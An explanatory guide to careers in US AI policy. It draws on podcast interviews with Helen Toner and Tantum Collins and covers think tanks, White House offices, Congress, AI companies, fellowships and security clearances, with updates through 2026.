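# Working on US AI policy in think tanks and government: the advice of Helen Toner and Tantum Collins

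## Who Toner and Collins were when they gave the advice

Helen Toner and Tantum "Teddy" Collins are specialists in US policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Rob Wiblin interviewed each of them at length for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to use their careers to tackle large global problems. Part of each interview covers how an outsider can get into AI policy work in Washington and be useful there. Toner was helping to build a research centre about six months old when she recorded *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). Collins was between two jobs at the White House when he recorded *Tantum Collins on what he’s learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023).

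First-hand accounts of this work are scarce. Wiblin told listeners in 2023 that the show seldom interviews people in policy jobs, because they usually cannot repeat the interesting things they know. Collins could talk because he was briefly out of office. Wiblin wanted to know how Toner had risen so quickly in a field that 80,000 Hours was urging its audience to consider. Careers are only a part of either conversation. Wiblin cut Toner's section on them short and pointed listeners to articles that 80,000 Hours had already published. Collins's career advice fills about twenty minutes of a three-hour recording.

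Both speakers assume some knowledge of how the US government is organised. The executive branch, headed by the president, consists of the White House, the departments (Defense, Energy, State and so on) and the agencies. Congress is separate and passes laws and budgets. Two White House offices come up repeatedly. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology, and the National Security Council (NSC) coordinates security policy. OSTP tends to plan further ahead, while the NSC works closer to the decisions of senior leaders. A think tank is a research organisation outside government whose staff write analysis and non-binding recommendations for policymakers. A security clearance is official permission to see classified information, granted only after a background investigation. Collins told Wiblin and Harris that no single body coordinated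 AI policy across all these offices in 2023. OSTP alone had several teams interested in AI policy, and he had worked on its national security team.

### Toner in 2019

In July 2019 Toner was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. She is Australian and, according to CSET, has a degree in chemical engineering from the University of Melbourne. Before CSET she was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable foundation, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. Then she took a break and went to Beijing for nine months. There she spent 20 hours a week studying Chinese, and also studied the Chinese AI industry as a research affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. She was still in China when she heard about the opening at CSET.

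A few weeks before the interview, Toner testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to examine the risks of American dealings with China. She said she prepared by scrolling through her colleagues' draft reports and copying their answers.

Toner had lived in Washington for about six months. While describing how people win agreement inside a large bureaucracy, she pointed out that "I personally haven't worked in the US government". She declined to be called a China expert. She rated her knowledge of machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, as "advanced beginner" level, which was often more than most people in the room had. She was about to start a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown, the kind of qualification she told listeners they would need.

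Toner's background makes her a better source on think tanks than on government agencies. She was recruiting for a think tank and knew what it wanted in a candidate, but she learned about the inside of an agency from colleagues who had served in one and from officials who brought questions to CSET.

### How CSET began

Toner told Wiblin and Harris that a combination of factors allowed CSET to get started, and she put demand first. Officials in Washington had to follow many subjects at once, and when a technical one such as AI came up, they had no quick way to learn about it or to tell sound analysis from cliché.

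The centre also had a leader whom those officials could trust. Jason Matheny, its first executive director, had run IARPA, the organisation that funds new technology for the US intelligence agencies, and he knew both the technology and the people. Georgetown provided a respected name, security experts and a dean at its School of Foreign Service who was keen on the project. Open Philanthropy provided $55 million, the largest grant it had made up to that time. Few people who want to found a think tank could get all of this, and Wiblin said he knew of no other organisation that had started with such prestigious affiliations and experienced staff. Toner agreed that this had made hiring and growth easier, and called the centre "really fortunate".

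The founders chose their subject by asking which technologies officials wanted to hear about and which would probably have large effects within a few years. They considered biotechnology but left it to the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, whose work they admired. CSET devoted its first two years to AI, on the understanding that it would move on if interest collapsed as interest in blockchain had. Interest grew instead, and CSET later added other subjects. CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025) lists the centre's current subjects as AI, advanced computing and biotechnology.

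From the start, CSET aimed to produce research and recommendations that would influence policy decisions, or at least the debate around them, and to train people who could go on to government jobs. Toner said the second goal arose because very few people knew machine learning in some detail and could also talk to an undersecretary of defense about that official's daily concerns. CSET therefore looked for early-career research fellows with a graduate degree and a couple of years of research experience, and gave them projects of several months to lead. Toner's career advice partly describes the kind of people she was trying to train.

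CSET's funding also creates a conflict of interest, which Wiblin disclosed before the 2019 interview. Open Philanthropy was CSET's biggest donor, a funder of 80,000 Hours and Toner's former employer. Wiblin repeated the disclosure in 2023, when he described the foundation as 80,000 Hours' biggest donor. That episode also advertised 16 vacancies at the foundation. 80,000 Hours was already recommending AI policy as a career when Wiblin did the interviews.

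Wiblin pressed Toner on whether anyone can predictably improve what a government does, and suggested that the government might do better to stay out of the way on AI. The conflict of interest matters most where the advice favours CSET, or favours entering the field at all. Collins, who had been a fellow at CSET, acknowledged his bias to Wiblin before praising its research.

### Collins in 2023

Collins worked at an AI company before he moved into policy. He had studied global affairs at Yale, international relations at Cambridge and philosophy of science at the London School of Economics, and had written the bestseller *Team of Teams* with General Stanley McChrystal. CSET's *Tantum Collins*, a short biography from his time as a fellow, describes him as proficient in Mandarin. He said that when he joined DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, he knew almost nothing about AI and at first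 had no idea what his colleagues were talking about.

He stayed for five and a half years and held several roles. By the end he was a research scientist and led a team called Meta-Research, which used machine learning to help run the laboratory. One of its tools matched newly released papers to the staff and projects most likely to need them.

While at DeepMind, Collins was also a nonresident fellow at CSET, affiliated with the centre but not on its regular staff. He then spent 12 months in 2021 and 2022 as assistant director for technology strategy at OSTP. GovAI's 2023 profile, *Tantum Collins*, describes the job as overseeing issues related to AI and national security.

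When Wiblin met him in London, Collins was a few weeks from going back. He had tentatively accepted a year's academic fellowship to study how machine learning might help governments follow their citizens' wishes, but people in Washington had persuaded him to return sooner than he intended. He stressed that he was speaking "100% as a private citizen" and had not yet begun the new job. Although he had some reason to be gentle about his future colleagues, he complained at length about the daily workings of the White House, where he said newcomers struggle to learn even simple procedures.

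Collins's advice on government is about the executive branch, mostly the White House. Asked how Congress behaves away from the cameras, he said he knew "almost nothing outside of news coverage." He gave no congressional briefings while at OSTP; other White House teams handled those.

The interview was also recorded some three months before it was published on 12 October 2023. Wiblin mentions that "a few days ago" OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligent systems, a promise it made in early July 2023. Collins's remark that he had left OSTP about six months earlier, in 2022, fits that date. At the time of the interview, the British government was still planning its first AI safety summit, and President Biden had not yet signed his executive order on AI.

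### What each did next

Toner joined the board of OpenAI in 2021. In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, she said she was invited because she had several years' experience in AI policy when few people had any, knew something about China and national security, and had for years taken seriously the company's aim of building artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking). In late 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

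Her explanation partly supports what she told listeners in 2019, that people with both technical and security knowledge were rare and would be in demand. It also shows how much timing helped her, since people who follow her path now enter a much more crowded field. In the same 2025 interview, she recalled that she had felt late when she took up AI around 2016, but that the large burst of interest came only with ChatGPT in 2022.

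Toner stayed at CSET, which made her interim executive director from 2 September 2025, succeeding Dewey Murdick. She was still interim when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. By August 2026, CSET listed her as executive director, and she had finished her master's degree. CSET's summary of her career includes no government post, so she still knows officials as an outside adviser, though far better than she did in 2019.

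Collins later returned to government. He handled AI issues at the NSC during the Biden administration as director for technology and national security, according to *Tantum Collins*, his author page at Penguin Random House. That was presumably the job he was about to start when Wiblin interviewed him. He now runs an AI research start-up. In less than ten years he has worked for an AI company, OSTP, the NSC and his start-up, and has held a think tank fellowship. His later career supports his advice on moving between these sectors, though he gave it before making the last two moves.

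### Two careers as evidence

Toner and Collins offer informed personal experience. Collins said people typically stay in most White House jobs for 12 to 24 months, but he didn't cite a source. Neither speaker gave figures on how many people apply for the jobs they describe, how many get them or how often any policy changes as a result. Both had done well, which is why Wiblin invited them. People who took the same steps and never got an offer, or who got one and left after a miserable year, might describe those steps differently.

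The two are also not fully independent of each other. Both had spent time at CSET, and both were talking to an interviewer whose organisation wanted more people in the field. They often agree, and this may be partly because they had moved in the same circles. Their agreement is stronger evidence where they reached the same view from different positions, Toner as someone hiring for a think tank in 2019 and Collins as a recent official four years later.

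Their advice is most reliable on what they saw for themselves, such as what CSET looked for in its first hires or how a newcomer at OSTP found out who was responsible for what. It is less reliable on what they had only heard from others. Toner often marked such answers with "I would guess", and Collins admitted that he had no idea how officials decide on clearances. They had the least experience of Congress. Neither had worked there by the time of the interviews, and the closest contact with it that either described was Toner's testimony to the US-China commission.

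## Choosing between a think tank, the government and an AI company

People can work on US AI policy at a think tank, in the executive branch, in Congress or at an AI company. Think tank researchers have time to study policy questions but no power to decide them, while officials have some power but very little time. Policy staff at an AI company work close to the technology, but most of their colleagues work on other things. Neither Toner nor Collins treated the choice as permanent. Toner hoped that CSET's researchers would go on to government jobs, and Collins wanted people to move in both directions between government and the AI companies.

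### Think tanks

Toner told Wiblin and Harris that many decision-makers in Washington have no time to compare options or draw up a specific plan. She thought CSET's researchers could help them by finding out what the current situation was and which changes were possible, more than by coming up with brilliant new ideas.

One of CSET's first projects shows what she meant. Officials wanted to know how the US compared with China in AI expertise and how it could do better. CSET's staff had time to collect statistics on where AI students and researchers were and how they moved between countries. One research fellow then went through the immigration rules, including the conditions on each visa and the routes from student status to permanent residence. Toner wanted an official to be able to pick three changes from the finished paper and act on them.

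The same project shows the main drawback of think tank work, which is that researchers can't make policy changes themselves and have to persuade somebody in government to make them. Toner thought letting in more AI scientists was the obvious step if one ignored politics, but Congress was deadlocked on immigration. Her colleagues therefore looked for changes that agencies or the president could make without a new law.

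Think tank researchers are also less free to choose their subjects than academics might expect. CSET picked topics partly based on which decisions were coming up soon. When Wiblin asked about future AI systems that could reason about anything, Toner said they were interesting to read about at weekends but not part of her job. She described Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI as working on somewhat bigger and more global questions. Applicants who care most about the long term should find out what a think tank's researchers spend their time on.

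Toner also noticed a clear difference between colleagues who had worked in a government agency and those who had not. She thought almost any government job would teach a person how officials reach decisions, even if it was less related to technology than the person wanted. But she advised checking first with someone who knew the field, because some jobs make certain later career moves harder.

### The White House and the agencies

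OSTP takes a longer view, and Collins described its work as more like research, such as planning how the government should fund the search for a cure for a disease. NSC staff are closer to senior leaders and have more immediate influence, but they spend more time reacting to events and less time thinking ahead. Collins called these comparisons "huge generalisations".

Most government jobs are outside the White House, and some of the most important are in unexpected places. The Department of Energy, for example, runs the national laboratories and much of the country's nuclear development and security, and it has a very large budget and a lot of authority over national security. Before he joined the government, Collins thought it built wind farms and the like. A job hunter who searched only for offices with "technology" or "AI" in the name would miss the department.

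Collins warned Wiblin and Harris that names and organisation charts are both poor guides to a group's power, and that some dull-sounding groups are very powerful. He found that people mostly shared this knowledge one to one over coffee, often only after the right introduction. When he started at Google, he could learn how the company worked from many videos, slides and documents. At the White House, a newcomer who wanted to use the office printer had to find a colleague who knew how or who had an old, partly outdated PDF.

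Collins thought this was partly because old institutions are slow to write things down, and partly because some people gain influence by knowing what others do not. He found less intrigue in the White House than he had feared, though. He advised accepting that networking matters and spending time on it. For someone weighing a job offer, this means asking people who have dealt with the office what it really decides.

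### Short stays and long careers

People in government tend to stay either very briefly or for a very long time. Collins gave the example of civil servants who join the State Department straight from university and remain until they retire. White House staff typically stay only 12 to 24 months, partly because of elections. Many are also on a detail, a fixed-term loan from a department or agency, and go back when it ends. A significant share of the people Collins met when he arrived at OSTP had left by the end of his 12 months there. He stayed much longer at DeepMind, but did not think his time there was far above the company's average.

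This turnover is especially harmful where so little is written down, because people take what they know with them when they leave. If a newcomer needs three months to learn whom to ask about what, a quarter of a 12-month posting is gone. Wiblin pointed out that permanent staff who dislike a project can wait for its sponsor to leave, and Collins expected a good deal of miscommunication between permanent and short-term staff. A short posting therefore suits work that a person can finish within a year, or that a career official is willing to carry on. A career job in a department is usually further from the president, but it leaves time to learn the system and see a project through.

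A detail can also end early. In June 2026 the Trump administration was shrinking the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies, and staff on detail there had apparently gone back to their home agencies (DiMolfetta, *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*, 2026). A month later the office's acting director announced a 30% staff cut (DiMolfetta, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, 2026). Staff on detail can return to their home agency, but someone who leaves a think tank or a company for a temporary government post may have no job to return to.

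### Government AI jobs in late 2026

White House leadership on AI policy has changed a great deal since Collins spoke in 2023, and was still changing in late 2026. Susie Wiles coordinated the departments and agencies for eight months while she was chief of staff, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. She no longer has that job. On 4 October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The group is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and others. Collins said in 2023 that no such body existed.

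OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, is still raising the long-range questions that Collins associated with the office. In an October 2026 interview, Kratsios argued that science was slowing down and that the private sector should play a larger part in it. Donovan (2026) disputes the evidence for a slowdown in *What’s Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*

Organisation charts can be misleading, as with the government's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

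In October the administration was planning to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays this from a story in The Information. Six weeks later, Clayton was set to run the cyber office alongside his other duties until the Senate confirmed a new director, as DiMolfetta reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (2026). Someone who had joined CAISSI in the spring to work for the Commerce Department could have had several new bosses by the end of the year.

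There are also signs of demand for AI skills. In June 2026 Trump directed the national security agencies to move faster on AI and to work more closely with AI companies, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Such an order creates work for people who understand the technology, though not necessarily new posts. None of these reports gives the number of AI staff at OSTP or the NSC, or the number of AI jobs the agencies are filling, so applicants will have to ask each office directly. They should also ask whom the team reports to and whether it has a permanent head.

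### Congress

Neither interview is much help to someone thinking of working in Congress. Collins knew that members had put AI provisions into some very large bills and believed that both chambers had groups working on AI, but he was not sure what those groups did. Toner said that members care a lot about re-election and mentioned a fellowship that places technologists in their offices.

Congressional staff work for either one member or a committee. They draft bills, prepare hearings and advise members on how to vote, and they usually cover several subjects at once. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope* (2019), Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, said that every congressional staffer he had met wanted more to read about AI. This suggests that a staffer who already knew about AI would have been useful at once. AI has become far more prominent since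 then, so this knowledge is probably less rare on Capitol Hill now.

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. The majority party chairs the committees and employs most of their staff, so the change should open committee jobs to Democrats and close some to Republicans. Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement, so much of the early work on AI may be investigating companies and agencies. Passing new laws will be harder. A bill still needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto, so a staffer could spend two years on a good AI bill that never becomes law.

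### AI companies

People who come from government are used to policy mattering most. At an AI company, Collins said, policy is one consideration among many, and the culture is mainly technical. The companies are taking policy more seriously, and he thought they could use more people who understand it. But most already had capable, well-staffed policy teams, so he saw a greater need for technical people in government than for policy people in the companies.

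Newcomers without a technical background must decide how much machine learning to learn. Collins described two levels. At the lower one, a person can explain ChatGPT about as well as an article in *The Economist* would. At the higher one, they can read paper abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and tell which advances are important and which are trivial. Reaching the higher level takes a lot of work, but not a PhD.

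Some people do well in policy jobs at these companies without ever getting there, though they may feel out of place, as Collins did at first at DeepMind. He warned that almost everyone starts out saying they want to learn the technical side. He compared this to his Hindi, whose alphabet he relearns every couple of years and then forgets. Applicants should be honest with themselves about whether they will put in the hours.

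Clark told 80,000 Hours that at OpenAI he spent perhaps half his time talking to policymakers and others about technical trends in AI and their likely effects. Technology companies had traditionally sent a lobbyist or former politician to Washington and kept their technical experts at head office, and he thought neither side learned enough that way. Policymakers found it helpful to meet someone who could describe where the technology might go over the next four or five years. But they also have reason to be careful with such advice, since the person giving it, unlike a think tank researcher or a civil servant, works for a business with a stake in the rules.

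### Finding out whether the work suits you

Collins suggested that technical people considering a move into policy find people who do the job they want, or something very close to it, and ask what their days are like. People in many government jobs will say they spend their time getting people from different offices into large meetings and bringing them to agreement. Someone who hates that, and who would miss theoretical discussions about computer science, should probably not take the job.

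Wiblin raised personal fit because an earlier guest, the journalist Ezra Klein, had been dismayed that so many people worried about AI safety joined AI companies and so few went to Washington. Wiblin suspected that some of them were right to think government work wouldn't suit them and would have "crashed and burned" there. Collins agreed that the two kinds of work call for very different temperaments. But he thought that some technical people had ruled out government work even though it would have suited them, and that a fair number could have done either. He added that it gets harder to talk to other people after ten years among engineers.

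This was only an impression, since Collins could not know how the people who stayed away would have done. His test is still worth using, because it takes only a few conversations. Fellowships let technical people try the work for longer.

### Can anyone predictably improve policy?

Some people doubt that anyone should do this work, and Wiblin told Toner that this was the objection he heard most often when he recommended AI policy as a career. The argument is that an adviser may understand the immediate effect of a recommendation, but its later effects depend on a chaotic system and include many unintended consequences. Even a very clever person who knows the system well may have no idea whether a given piece of advice will help or do harm.

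Toner accepted this as an argument against grand plans with many steps that depend on many people, but she did not think most policy work was like that. Overworked officials make decisions on subjects they have had no time to learn about, while also thinking about their families and their next job. Someone who understands the technology, cares about the outcome and can work with these officials will find many chances to improve a decision slightly, often just by raising a consideration nobody else has thought of.

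Her example was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy and his advisers had to decide how to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. She had read in Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson that Robert Kennedy significantly influenced the discussions because he thought more about the effects on civilians than the others seemed to. Toner admitted the example was "kind of a grandiose" one. Robert Kennedy was also the president's brother and the attorney general, so his colleagues had reasons to listen to him that don't apply to a new policy adviser.

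Toner's testimony to the US-China commission is closer to what most advisers can expect. She told the commissioners that AI was not like a rocket or an aircraft, which a country can try to keep within its borders. AI researchers shared most of their results openly, she said, and restrictions that they resented might drive the best of them abroad. She wanted to correct one mistaken comparison before it led to bad recommendations.

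This is a good answer to the claim that policy advice is useless, but only a partial answer to the claim that it is unpredictable. Small changes can also turn out badly, and an adviser who makes many will seldom learn how each one ended. Toner's case is strongest when an official is about to act on a plain factual error, since correcting it is more likely to help than harm, and weaker when informed people disagree about what the government should do.

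### Waiting for a rare moment

Toner also warned about building a career around a moment like Robert Kennedy's. Some jobs let a person make small improvements often, while others might matter enormously if a crisis comes. The crisis will probably not come, and anyone who bet on it will then have spent most of a career on much less important things. Toner said such people may well feel later that they achieved little, even if the gamble was reasonable when they made it.

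The chance of being present at a decisive moment depends on how long someone stays in a post. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 5% each year and that one year's luck does not affect the next. The chance of missing out every year for *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of being present at least once is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is about 10% for a two-year White House posting and about 40% for ten years, and it first exceeds 50% in the fourteenth year.

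A job closer to the top makes up for only part of this. If the yearly chance at the NSC were 15%, also an invented figure, two years there would give about a 28% chance, still less than ten years in the 5% job. Several short postings can give the same total chance as one long one if each is close enough to the decisions. The real yearly chance may be much lower than 5% or 15%, since Toner described Robert Kennedy's experience as coming once in many lifetimes. At 1% a year, even a 30-year career would give only about a 26% chance. It is safer to choose a job whose ordinary work seems worth doing even if such a chance never comes.

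## Getting hired: skills, degrees, fellowships and security clearances

### Two kinds of knowledge

Toner told Wiblin and Harris that AI policy was hard to enter because few jobs in 2019 dealt specifically with AI and security, but easy in another sense because very few candidates knew both subjects well. She expected the number of jobs to grow. She advised learning the basics of machine learning, for instance from an online course that covers the technical details, and then trying to "marinate in the national security world".

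The second part probably takes longer. Toner listed military history, current operations, security policy and cybersecurity. She also wanted newcomers to know what people in the field worry about and which concepts they take for granted. Officials get frustrated when an outsider says the State Department should do something without knowing how the department makes decisions, just as machine learning researchers do when someone from Washington talks about "AI" without saying which kind.

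Because AI posts were scarce, Toner suggested specialising in a neighbouring field with more jobs, such as cybersecurity. Someone with a strong security background who was also thoughtful about AI would be well placed when AI posts opened. The two fields have since moved closer together. In 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technical experts in Washington, started a fast-track fellowship to address what it called, in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government*, an urgent shortage of government staff who could respond to AI security problems. Horizon has a reason to stress the shortage because it recruits for these jobs, but Collins had described much the same shortage in 2023. He thought the government also lacked people who knew the AI community well, so someone who has worked among AI researchers without being one has something to offer.

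### Degrees and internships

Toner thought anyone serious about this work would need a graduate degree. She recommended the security studies master's at Georgetown, which she chose herself, and the international relations master's at Johns Hopkins's School of Advanced International Studies. She said policy employers also respect law degrees. Whether a master's is enough or a PhD is better depends on the job. CSET was happy to hire research fellows from economics, law, history or international relations, even with only a casual knowledge of AI, as long as they were willing to think technically.

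Graduate students can also apply for summer internships, which Toner guessed were the best way in for people not yet qualified for a job like those at CSET. Interns often do dull work, such as going to events and taking notes, but they meet people and see how Washington works.

Horizon's 2027 entry rules are looser than Toner's advice. Horizon says it values attitude, abilities and knowledge more than formal credentials, and it counts three years of relevant full-time work as equivalent to a PhD. Other employers may be stricter, and a degree may matter more for promotion than for a first job. Even so, someone who already has a doctorate in machine learning should probably apply for a fellowship before paying for a second degree. A master's makes more sense for a recent graduate with little work experience.

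Some readers will also consider studying in China. Toner disliked the label "China specialist" and advised choosing a narrower subject, such as the Chinese economy or military policy. She suggested learning some of the language, history and politics at home and then taking a course in China. The Yenching Academy and the Schwarzman Scholarship are two well-known one-year master's programmes in Beijing, but she warned that Schwarzman students can become cut off from the city. She thought even modest knowledge of China helped a career in Washington, because most people there knew less. However, time in China can make it harder to get a security clearance.

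### Fellowships and other ways in

Collins told Wiblin and Harris that technical people should talk to people who already do the work and look for "gateway individuals or institutions". He named CSET, the Horizon Fellowship and the fellowship of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). He liked Horizon because, besides paying fellows, it teaches them how Washington works and helps them find a host.

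Horizon places people in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Past hosts include the Commerce and State departments and the Senate Commerce Committee. Applicants don't need policy experience, but they must show expertise in their technology, which can come from coursework, research, policy writing or serious private study. The terms for 2027 come from Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

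| Level | Typical background | Base salary | First term | Where they can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years' work, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months | Think tanks only |
| Fellow | 3 or more years' relevant work, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months | Agencies, Congress or think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 or more years' work, including leadership | $190,000 or more | 12 months | Agencies, Congress or think tanks |

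Applications for the 2027 Horizon fellowship closed on 30 August 2026. Candidates answer written questions, provide references, do interviews and complete a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Fellows train part-time and remotely from January to March, look for a host in April and May, and usually start in the summer. The process takes about a year, so applicants should not quit their jobs when they apply. The Horizon Institute for Public Service requires all fellows to be eligible to work in the United States. An earlier call, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, listed citizens and green-card holders (permanent residents) among those who could apply.

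Some programmes require a smaller commitment. In 2026, Horizon and the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, ran a short workshop where participants could meet hiring managers. Many past participants went on to the Horizon Fellowship or the foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026). Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026) describes a remote programme that runs from September to May for people who are not looking for a full-time placement, such as graduate students who want to do policy projects alongside their research. The fast-track fellowship is for people who already have policy or government experience, and its deadline was 22 July.

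The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and early 2026, according to its job advert *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Horizon says it finds a host for nearly every fellow and that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. But it chooses people who are likely to succeed, and some would have found such jobs anyway. A fairer test would compare fellows with similar people who just missed a place. In The People Lab's *Getting your foot in the door* (2025), Harvard researchers did this for a government fellowship by tracking the later jobs and studies of fellows and equally motivated finalists. Horizon gives no such comparison with its 90% figure, and it does not say how many people apply.

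Toner recommended two older programmes to people with technical training. The better known, the AAAS fellowship, takes US citizens, mostly with doctorates in science or engineering, and has traditionally placed them in federal agencies and Congress for a year. TechCongress puts technologists in congressional offices. Applicants should ask both programmes about their 2027 plans, and ask AAAS which agencies are still taking fellows, since an agency that is cutting staff may have no room.

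### From CSET into government

Several people have gone from CSET to government, as Toner hoped. Jason Matheny, its first director, left for a senior White House technology post in 2021. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow, went to the NSC that year. Ben Buchanan, who led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, joined OSTP and later became the White House's special adviser on AI. Saif Khan, a research fellow who studied the computer chip supply chain, became a director at the NSC. Collins made a similar move into government.

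These moves are less encouraging for a beginner than they look. Matheny had already run a government research agency, and Chhabra had worked at the Pentagon and the NSC. Khan is the closest to the early-career researcher Toner had in mind. All five worked for the Biden administration, which had many posts to fill when it took office. Successful moves are also easy to find because the White House announces appointments and people list them in their biographies, while there is no public record of a research fellow's rejected applications. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many CSET researchers wanted to move into government.

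A fellowship can offer a shorter version of the same route. Brian O'Neil, who studied biological threats at Georgetown, planned to start his Horizon fellowship at the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, and then move to the executive branch, according to Georgetown University's *Alumni Profiles*.

### The criticism of donor-funded fellows

In October 2023, the day after 80,000 Hours published Collins's interview, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. Critics told him this gave one network of donors and advisers too much influence. They feared the fellows would draw attention from present harms to speculative future catastrophes, and would favour licensing rules that suited the leading AI companies.

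Horizon responds that it does not control what fellows do. Under its 2027 terms, fellows choose which hosts to approach, and the host fully supervises and directs their work. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that a donor gives fellows orders, but a weaker one to the charge of influence, because Horizon still selects and trains the fellows, and an office with a small budget will find it hard to refuse a free expert. The joint workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation suggests that Horizon now recruits from a wider political range, though this doesn't settle the question of influence either.

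The advice in the two interviews came from the same network, since Open Philanthropy also funded CSET and 80,000 Hours. Remco Zwetsloot, who Collins said ran the Horizon Fellowship with Joan Gass, had been a CSET research fellow. Horizon may well be a good programme, but Collins's recommendation is not independent evidence of that. Fellows should be prepared for colleagues to ask who pays them.

### Why a clearance matters

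Collins said that few decisions depend on classified information. But almost all of the most senior decision-makers hold clearances and want to know as much as possible, so the meetings and briefing papers closest to a decision often include classified reports, whether or not they are needed. An adviser without a clearance can't attend those meetings or read those papers.

*Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the research organisation RAND, explains how security clearances work. Collins complained that Washington lacked plain documents of this kind. An applicant must be a US citizen, and a government agency must sponsor them for a job that requires access to classified information. The process starts with a conditional job offer. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, and the agency does a first screening. Investigators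 check the answers and usually interview the applicant, and an official called an adjudicator decides whether to grant the clearance. The government then keeps running automatic checks for as long as the person stays in the job.

Collins therefore advised taking a job that comes with a clearance if possible, because later employers like to hire someone who already has one. A clearance holder who moves to another job at the same or a lower level within the Department of War waits about two days for approval, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council has no reliable figure yet for moves between other agencies. A clearance may become inactive when its holder takes a job that doesn't need one, but according to Walsh and Beaghley's guide, the person remains eligible for a set period.

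### How long a clearance takes

A first clearance takes much longer. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, reports that employees of defence contractors waited an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 for a Secret clearance, according to the latest figures, for April to June 2026. More than half of the wait for a Secret clearance was for a decision after the investigation had finished.

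Figures for the whole government are lower but less certain. In the last quarter of 2025, a Top Secret clearance took 205 days. Jones points out in *DCSA Processing Times* that official reports first gave 104 days for a Secret clearance in that quarter and later gave 92, without explaining the change. Older figures are less reliable still, as GAO, Congress's auditor, found that much of the official data for 2020 to 2024 understated how long the process took. Until recently, officials often reported only the fastest 90% of cases, so a new average can look like a slowdown when only the method has changed.

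The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting start work before the final decision, after a quicker preliminary check. However, only about half of agencies supplied data, and the figure includes jobs that need no clearance. A new policy adviser who starts this way may be limited to unclassified work for months.

### Foreign contacts

Collins spent much of his life outside the United States and said foreign ties made it slightly harder to get a clearance. Applicants must list their foreign travel and foreign contacts, and he found it unclear who counted as a contact. Listing too many people creates needless work, while listing too few can break the law. He thought it was "definitely worth it to pay a lawyer for one hour".

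The RAND guide makes the rule somewhat clearer. Applicants should list a foreign national if they have had close or continuing contact during the period the form covers and are bound to that person by affection, influence, common interests or obligation. Naturalised Americans and people with both US and foreign citizenship do not count as foreign nationals. Applicants should probably list a close foreign friend from a master's course in London, but not someone they met once at a conference. The guide advises people who are unsure to ask their employer's security office, which costs nothing. A lawyer is still useful for a complicated case because, unlike the security office, a lawyer works for the applicant.

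Both speakers' advice depends on the applicant being completely honest. Failing to disclose a foreign tie can itself disqualify an applicant under the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which adjudicators in every agency must apply. The government also expects applicants to answer in their own words, without help from AI tools.

### Can someone who has lived in China get a clearance?

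Toner expected her nine months in Beijing to be a bigger problem for getting a security clearance than her Australian nationality. She understood that officials worried most about close and continuing contacts with people in China. She therefore hoped that someone who had studied there but not kept in touch with the people they met could still get a clearance, and she believed others had done so. She had no direct experience of the process, as she was not yet a US citizen and had not applied.

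The official guidelines mostly support her. They contain no list of forbidden countries, and adjudicators have to consider the whole person. A foreign friendship counts against an applicant if it creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation. It counts for less if the applicant feels little obligation to the friend or has deep and long-standing ties to the United States. But adjudicators also consider whether the friend's country is known to target Americans for secrets, as China is, and they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

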